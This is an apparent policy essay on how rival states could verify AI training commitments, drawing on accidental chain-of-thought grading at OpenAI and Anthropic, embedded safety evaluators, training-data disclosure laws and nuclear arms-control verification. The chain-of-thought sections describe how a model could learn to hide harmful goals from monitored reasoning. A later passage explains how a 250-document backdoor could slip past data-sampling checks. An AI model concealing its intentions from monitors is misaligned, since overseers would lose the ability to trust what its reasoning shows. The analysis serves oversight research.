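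B's intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without A's consent. States have long experience with these methods, which would be very useful if A were obstructing inspectors. But Baker and colleagues consider intelligence more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to verify. B may be unwilling to explain how it learned about a secret training run, and other states may suspect that it invented the accusation.

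A's power over its staff weakens whistleblowing and interviews most when B has the least other evidence. Neither method is likely to expose a small, loyal team working for A's security services.

### Did the graders see the reasoning?

Training practices may leave no trace in a dataset, so insiders and records both matter for verifying them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stated the rule that graders must not see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Two leading developers have discovered that they had let graders see this reasoning by mistake.

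At Anthropic, the technical error described earlier exposed the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for one model. Redwood Research also describes an older model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning graders saw, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research speculates that the later errors happened because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

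Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's case. OpenAI built a system to automatically detect accidental grading of a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. It scanned its past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read this reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

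If a treaty contained this rule, B could begin by checking the code that assembles each grader's input. An inspector who read the right file would see the fault, but a developer may have many training tasks, each with its own code. B would also need a hash or an attestation to show that A had run this code. The rule would need careful wording, because Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer instead of the separate field meant for reasoning. If so, code that removes the field would still pass some reasoning to the grader.

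Logs of what each grader received are the most direct evidence. A random sample of 100 episodes would miss an error affecting 1.5% of episodes about 22% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss it about 1% of the time. A program could also search every stored input for text from the same episode's reasoning. This would find much rarer errors but would miss a reworded summary of the reasoning. Both checks work only if A kept the logs and didn't edit them, so the developer should send B a hash of each batch during training.

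Another test from Redwood Research needs only the grader and some stored episodes, which avoids most of the difficulty of replaying reinforcement learning. The inspector changes only the written reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. B could also rerun the grader to look for edited logs. If A had deleted the reasoning from the stored inputs, the grader might now give scores that differ from those it gave during training.

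But a grader can have access to the reasoning with little effect on its scores. Redwood Research reports that access had no easily measured effect on the scores in OpenAI's case, although the comparison couldn't rule out a change in about 1% of them. Re-scoring could therefore clear a run that had broken the rule against access, because the test detects only changes in the scores.

The finished models showed even less. OpenAI scores how well a model's reasoning lets others monitor its behaviour, and this score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. B could have tested these models for months without finding a sign of the breach.

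Staff could tell B what the rule was supposed to be, whether anyone had made exceptions and who checked the code, but they couldn't report an error they didn't know about. Anthropic's error went unnoticed for a long time, so an engineer there could have given an inspector an honest but false assurance. Staff testimony would be more useful against a deliberate breach, because someone would know they had written the code that exposed the reasoning or altered the logs afterwards.

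B would then have to judge how serious a breach was. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that its mistake had probably done little damage, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still described how OpenAI's tests could have missed the damage. If a model mentioned harmful goals in one in 1,000 affected episodes and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning them while its overall score stayed the same. Whether 1.5% of the training was enough for this depends partly on the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

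The reviewer also found that the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively. A rival state would probably assume the same. It would want the logs themselves, or a search of them on a trusted cluster, before accepting that a breach had been small and accidental.

Even full compliance might not achieve the rule's purpose. Redwood Research notes that developers sometimes train models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on reasoning that hides a model's intentions. Rewarding good answers can also change how a model reasons, even if the grader never sees the reasoning.

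### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works inside a developer for months could examine its code and logs and get to know its staff. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic committed to adopting the proposal unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would assess whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.

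METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, using unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR team has six members, who have company computers and office space. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report.

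OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will use checkpoints and records of episodes to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

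Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project that comes closest to checking a training practice. Six researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI, and one of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will receive relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, including the available reasoning and the rewards. If those records include what the graders received, the team could look for the error that OpenAI found in its earlier models.

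The table compares the two most detailed arrangements with what B would want. The details about Anthropic's staff come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | B's inspectors in A's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI | B, or a body that both states accept |
| What they can examine | Internal systems, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material for agreed questions, models and periods | Anything needed to test the declaration and look for undeclared work |
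| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material it considers too sensitive or impractical to share, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Only what the two states have agreed |
| Which staff they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI; the team can suggest others | Anyone, in private |
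| Who controls the findings | METR can publish; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo can publish its conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | B's government receives them without A's approval |

The limits on Apollo's work matter most when checking whether OpenAI declared all its training. Apollo may examine only agreed models and periods, so it can't establish that OpenAI trained nothing else. METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of noticing an unfamiliar training run, but its agreement doesn't cover computers outside the company.

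Conversations with staff are also more restricted at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under similar terms in a treaty, an inspector who learned of a hidden training run from an engineer might be unable to pass on the engineer's account.

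Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody outside the company has access to its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

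Staff may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation and says employees have the right to report to government agencies, but the agencies it gives as examples are all American. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Any such fear would be much greater if staff were talking to someone who worked for a rival government.

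Trade secrets have already limited the access of evaluators that companies chose themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says evaluators lack full employee-like access largely because of intellectual property. Anthropic won't show METR its model architecture, so A would be unlikely to show its companies' architectures to B's engineers. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but those regulators have legal authority over the banks, and B has none over A's companies. The resident inspectors that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged under the INF Treaty are a closer precedent, though they monitored missile plants from the gates and did not work alongside the engineers.

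In Amodei's proposal, a company can invite evaluators in on its own, while coordination with authoritarian governments is a later and considerably harder step. B could still learn something from the evaluators' published reports, especially about honest mistakes. To rely on a favourable report, B would need to know what A had removed from it and whether A's government could have pressured the people who wrote it.

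## Training-data disclosure and inspection under existing law

Evaluators inside AI companies see only what the companies agree to show them, but a government can order developers under its jurisdiction to disclose more. The European Union, California and China already require developers to provide information about their training data. Legislators wrote these rules to address copyright, privacy, consumer protection and illegal content, but the results give some idea of what A's developers might disclose under a treaty and how B might check it.

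### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers write the summary on a six-page form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form. The first part covers general information about the developer, the model and the types of data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The last covers limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content. The form applies to every stage from pre-training to the final adjustments, but developers can give broad ranges instead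 of exact quantities. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this weakness.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding documents, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

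In January 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training-data summaries from six of the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. They did find four from smaller developers, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

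The number of published summaries grew after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing. On 29 August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six large developers, and 46 models whose summaries appeared to be missing. The threat of fines may not explain all of the growth, since some of it came from new models and from documents for older Microsoft models.

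Chinese companies have already described their training data on the same form as their American rivals. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

Most of these descriptions are poor. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The best grades went mainly to small or open projects. In August, the lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers mentioned the public web archive Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so readers could not tell which pages the corpus contained.

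The evaluators read the summaries and not the datasets, so the grades measure how well a developer completed the form, and a false summary could receive an A. The Commission can demand supporting documents and fine a company for misleading answers. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, but tests on a finished model are weak evidence that certain data was absent from training.

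### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system they have released since January 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material.

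Lawmakers weakened the bill after companies raised concerns about trade secrets and competition. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the bill at first required "a description" of the data, but lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. Treaty negotiators would face similar pressure, and governments would have their own secrets to protect as well.

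The law provides no standard form and assigns no agency to check the disclosures. California's attorney general can probably enforce it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose caused them injury and financial loss. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure could help copyright holders sue the developer, so a company may prefer to risk the smaller penalty for not disclosing.

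OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted training-data disclosures. OpenAI's is short and lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

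xAI, the developer of Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and destroys its trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, and xAI appealed.

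Meanwhile, xAI has published training-data summaries for two Grok models using the EU's more structured form. It can evidently describe its data to some extent without revealing every secret, although the lab gave both summaries middling grades.

### China's inspections and sampling standard

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, give regulators a more direct role. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspections. On request, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how they labelled it, and provide any technical and data support inspectors need. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. B could ask for similar rights, but A would have much less reason to trust B's inspectors with its secrets.

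The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, contains detailed tests for training data. Its drafters included Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Providers can use it to assess themselves, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must check again after collection, then filter all the data before training. The forbidden content includes incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, and breaches of intellectual property or privacy. These categories would be hard to use in a treaty because foreign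 inspectors would often disagree about what belongs in them.

An appendix describes how to check that the filtering worked. For each type of data, such as text or images, the evaluator applies two tests:

- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Keyword searches, classifiers or similar tools examine a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

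The appendix is for reference, but it gives unusually concrete numbers. The table shows how they would apply to a corpus of a billion documents if neither the people nor the tools made mistakes.

| Unacceptable documents in the corpus | Expected among 4,000 documents | Manual test | Expected in the 10% sample | Tool test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (5%) | 200 | Almost always fails | 5 million | Fails |
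| 40 million (4%) | 160 | Fails about half the time | 4 million | Fails |
| 30 million (3%) | 120 | Almost always passes | 3 million | Fails |
| 750,000 (0.075%) | 3 | Passes | 75,000 | Passes |
| 250 | 0.001 | Passes | 25 | Passes |

A manual sample of 4,000 is therefore large enough to tell a corpus with 3% unacceptable content from one with 5%. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference, so B could use a sample of the same size to check a much larger model's training data against a rule like the 5% limit on virology.

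The tests would pass a corpus containing the 250 documents needed to plant a backdoor. The 10% sample would probably include about 25 of them, but the pass mark allows 2 million failures in a sample of that size. (The standard separately requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors.)

To check A's promise, the two states would have to raise the pass mark to 100%. A manual sample of 4,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including a forbidden one only if the corpus contained about 750,000 of them. The 10% sample would have the same chance if the corpus contained 29. B would still need a tool that could recognise a forbidden document without raising too many false alarms.

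Another weakness of the tool test is that a provider can check its data with the same classifier it used to filter them. The data would pass easily, including any harmful documents the classifier missed the first time. B would want to choose its own tool, or at least test A's on documents A had not seen.

Some of the standard's other samples are much smaller. To check for material whose owners had barred its collection, evaluators examine only 100 items of the data that a provider collected itself. If 1% of that data were barred material, the evaluators would find no barred items more than a third of the time.

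The sampling rules also depend on evaluators receiving the real dataset. The standard requires records of where data came from but not a commitment to the corpus before training, so a provider could present a cleaner copy.

Outsiders can count the missing summaries in Europe, but the Chinese standard does not require providers to publish their test results. In the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

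### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data often rest on three mistaken assumptions. They compare these laws with American food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency use as a model.

The first problem is that the information a law requires may not serve the law's purpose, a mismatch called a specification gap. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their private messages learns nothing from a statement that the data "may include" personal information. They would need to submit a message and be told whether it was in the data. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents a population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

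The EU and California summaries may help a reader understand the general sources of a corpus, but a copyright holder usually can't tell from them whether it contains a particular book. China's standard fits its purpose better because it limits the share of unacceptable content, which a random sample can measure. None of the three regimes requires the search for individual forbidden files that A's promise would call for.

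A US court went further than either disclosure law in Tremblay v. OpenAI by allowing copyright holders to inspect the company's training data. Shen and colleagues warn that even with such access, an inspector without technical expertise might search only for exact strings of words.

The second mistake is to assume that companies will comply and tell the truth. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

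California has small penalties, no dedicated agency and no practical way to check what companies disclose. In Europe, enforcement appears to have led more companies to publish summaries, but there is little evidence yet about whether those summaries are accurate. China's standard includes the kind of random checks that the American agencies abandoned, but without public results it is hard to know how often anyone carries them out or what happens after a failure.

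The third mistake is to assume that disclosure will change what companies do. Consumers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also respond unexpectedly. After a US law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because companies faced little risk of a penalty for over-reporting. AI developers can similarly over-report by stating that their data "may include" almost anything.

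This argument is less of a problem for a treaty. B's government could employ experts to read A's declaration, and would have a strong reason to act on what they found. A could not protect itself with a vague admission either, because saying that its corpus might include BDL-4 data would mean admitting a possible violation. China's 5% rule doesn't depend on consumers, since it directly forbids the use of some sources.

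### The case for disclosure laws

The European Commission describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". The AI Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and the Commission can demand further information from a developer. On this view, the summary is meant to alert copyright holders and regulators to possible problems, and it would be unfair to judge it as an audit.

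The burden also appears manageable. The Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face completed the form well before most large companies had published anything, so a lack of staff or money can't explain their delay. In California, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it obtained from other people, and notes that several of xAI's competitors are already working to comply.

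Shen and colleagues recommend that disclosure rules have clear goals, a standard format, an agency with enough resources to enforce them, and support for outside experts who can interpret the results. The AI Accountability Lab already does some of this interpretation for the European summaries. Its December count is good evidence that a common form and the prospect of fines can produce declarations, but it can't show that they are true.

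### What could carry over to a treaty

A common format would be the easiest part to borrow, since developers in both the United States and China have already filled one in. A and B would need to add the exact version of each dataset, a hash of the corpus, and the treaty's own categories, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. They could keep the more sensitive answers confidential, since B needs to read them but the public doesn't.

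They could also adopt sampling rules like China's, with a fixed sample size, a pass mark and separate tests by people and software. The tests could run on a trusted cluster to protect A's data. The Interim Measures are a starting point for inspection rights, because they list subjects that a provider must explain and require officials to protect what they learn. Both governments would have to consent to such rights, and each would probably demand the same access it gave.

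Legal compulsion would not carry over in the same way. The Commission can put pressure on DeepSeek because DeepSeek wants to offer its models in Europe. It has no such leverage over a model that a Chinese laboratory keeps for its own use or trains for the army. A's government could compel its own developers to answer, but B would then receive the evidence through the government it was trying to check. If A had ordered the violation, its regulators would have little reason to expose it. B could not fine A for refusing an inspection, so the two states would have to agree in advance on how to interpret a refusal and how B could respond.

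## What arms control verification achieved, and where it failed

Rival states have agreed to inspections of some of their most secret weapons, even though none could force another to agree. Their experience is evidence on whether rivals can check a secret object or process without learning the secret, which is the question A and B face.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) warns that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, while the parties to arms control treaties check one another's compliance with agreed limits. Technology has constrained both, but Panda considers politics the main obstacle.

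### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy.

According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960, while Washington proposed 20. In 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Kennedy later wrote to Khrushchev that the United States had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped Moscow would make a similar move. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Moscow would allow two or three.

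Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Suppose seismographs left 50 unexplained events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching any particular event, and seven a 14% chance. Scientists can calculate those odds, but not how high they must be to deter a secret test.

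Better technology did not settle the dispute over inspections either. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that Washington thought the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, although advances in seismology had made Washington's insistence on inspections look unwarranted. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

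### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at a former missile plant in the other's country, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). American inspectors went to Votkinsk, which had produced the banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

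According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant. So they checked what came out and learned little about how either country made missiles.

Votkinsk still produced intercontinental missiles, which the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times (2015) describes CargoScan, an X-ray machine that the Americans brought to check that none of the missiles leaving by rail was an SS-20. The machine was late, partly because the two sides took a long time to agree on the details. Opponents in Washington cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. The two sides later changed CargoScan's equipment and procedures to meet Soviet objections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system could still do what the parties had agreed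 it should do.

This is good evidence that rivals can check compliance without revealing secrets. The inspectors only needed to know which of two missiles was in the rail car, and a factory has few exits big enough for large missiles. Monitoring at the two plants continued until 2001.

However, the inspectors' evidence covered only the places they watched. In 2019 the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a new banned missile, which Russia denied. A different Russian company had developed that missile, so monitors at the gates of Votkinsk would probably not have detected it. B would face the same problem if it inspected A's main laboratory while another organization trained the forbidden model.

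### Inspecting industries with lawful uses

Treaties with many members usually can't rely on every state inspecting every other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties, while international institutions provided the inspectors in 47% of cases under multilateral treaties.

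The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors check declared weapons, their destruction and parts of the civilian chemical industry. A member that suspects another of a violation can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory.

The convention lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

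The restriction on samples closely resembles the pass-or-fail answer from a trusted cluster, since the inspector learns whether a forbidden substance is present without learning the factory's recipe. Logging off the computers would work much less well for A and B, because the evidence about training is on the computers, while a chemical inspector can still test the pipes.

In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. But Syria's declaration, made when it joined in 2013, proved incomplete, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states hesitate to accuse a violator protected by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically. A government that suspected a violation could then act on an agreed signal without first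 making a public accusation.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It compares a state's records with measurements of its nuclear material, and uses seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Panda describes the agency's main purpose as detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" in time. For plutonium, the IAEA sets that quantity at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. A's promise on pathogen data has no comparable allowance for small amounts.

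Iraq showed that inspections focused on declared material can miss a secret programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found that the declared material was still there. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, including work elsewhere on the same site.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which asks participating states for broader declarations and gives inspectors more access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to look for microscopic particles left by undeclared nuclear work. Copying or deleting a training file need not leave any such trace.

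The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no standing body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union was a member but ran a large secret weapons programme, and the West learned much about its scale from defectors, beginning in 1989. Insiders can therefore expose violations when a treaty provides no inspections, but in this case they did so years after the violation began.

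Negotiations to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* helps explain why the technology also made agreement harder. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

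### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear treaties have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to observe than the warheads they carry. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads under inspection, a state could hand over a fake and keep the real weapon. An inspector who examined the object closely enough to rule this out might learn how to build a warhead.

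*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* describes two ways to test whether an object is a real warhead. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but this tells the host (the state that owns the warhead) exactly which properties a fake must have. A template test compares the object with a reference warhead already accepted as real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* proposes that inspectors obtain the reference by visiting a missile base unannounced and choosing a deployed weapon at random.

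Either test can use an information barrier. A detector takes detailed measurements, a closed computer analyses them, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the computer doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't programmed it to show green. A modern chip has millions of components, many too small for X-ray imaging to reveal, so it is very hard for either side to be sure.

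The zero-knowledge method avoids taking the secret measurement. Glaser and colleagues explain the principle with marbles. A host wants to show that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, the host picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and confirms that the buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held equal numbers, but the inspector can't tell how many because the inspector didn't count the last pair beforehand.

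*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes a more developed version. The protocol sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors. More neutrons reach the detectors behind thinner or less absorbent parts. This pattern would reveal the warhead's design, so the host hides it by preloading the detectors with the opposite pattern, like a photographic negative.

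For each detector, the final count is

(Nₘₐₓ − N_ref) + N_item

Nₘₐₓ is the count the beam would produce with nothing in its path. N_ref is the count it would produce through the reference warhead, and N_item is the count through the object under test. The part in brackets is the secret preload.

Suppose Nₘₐₓ is 1,000 and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce a count of 300 at one detector. The host preloads that detector with 700, and a matching object brings the total to 1,000. At a detector behind a thicker part, the preload might be 850 and the object might add 150, again giving 1,000. Every detector gives the same result apart from random variation, typically about 32 counts in either direction. The inspector could have predicted this result without a warhead in the room, so it reveals nothing about the design. If a fake added 450 at the first detector, the total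 would be 1,150, well outside the typical variation.

The host could try to cheat by preparing a preload that matches the fake. To prevent this, the host supplies a set of detectors for each object, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference and which with the test object. If one set is preloaded to match a fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of putting it behind the wrong object. A cheating host therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also risks exposing the host's secret, because a mismatched preload can leave part of the warhead's pattern visible.

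### What the laboratory tests showed

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on hidden arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. They used seven detectors that record neutrons as visible bubbles and have no electronics to tamper with. When the arrangement matched the reference, the bubble counts were uniform to within the expected random variation.

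Philippe and colleagues also tried four fakes. The test clearly detected a reversed arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, and chance alone would produce that result about 1.3% of the time. They recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

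In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) report a test that used uranium. They built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to inspect individually. Potentially secret signals pass through only 15 of them. The device has no software and counts neutrons only in time windows that the two sides have agreed on, including one in which uranium-235 strongly absorbs them. The host also places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to disguise the object's composition.

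The researchers used highly enriched uranium to represent a real warhead component and depleted uranium to represent a fake. For each material, they divided the count in the absorbing window by the count in a window where neither material absorbs strongly. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. This difference was about six times the combined measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

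These objects were much simpler than a warhead. The team did not test plutonium or a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape, and it did not work out a full procedure for certifying the equipment. The experiments show that a physical comparison can protect a secret under controlled conditions. No treaty has used the method, and Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has attempted verified warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

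### How training data differs from weapons

The table compares a warhead or missile with a file of training data.

| | Warhead or missile | Training file |
|---|---|---|
| Making another one | Needs specialised facilities and materials | Takes seconds and may leave no trace |
| Physical signature | Size, shape, or the way its materials absorb or emit radiation | None that distinguishes a forbidden file from a permitted one |
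| Disguise | Limited by materials and by the need to work | A language model can reword the file and keep the facts |
| Fixing its identity | Seals, or comparisons within a margin of error | A hash depends on every character |
| Searching for it | Inspectors visit sites and measure objects | A program can read every file it is given |

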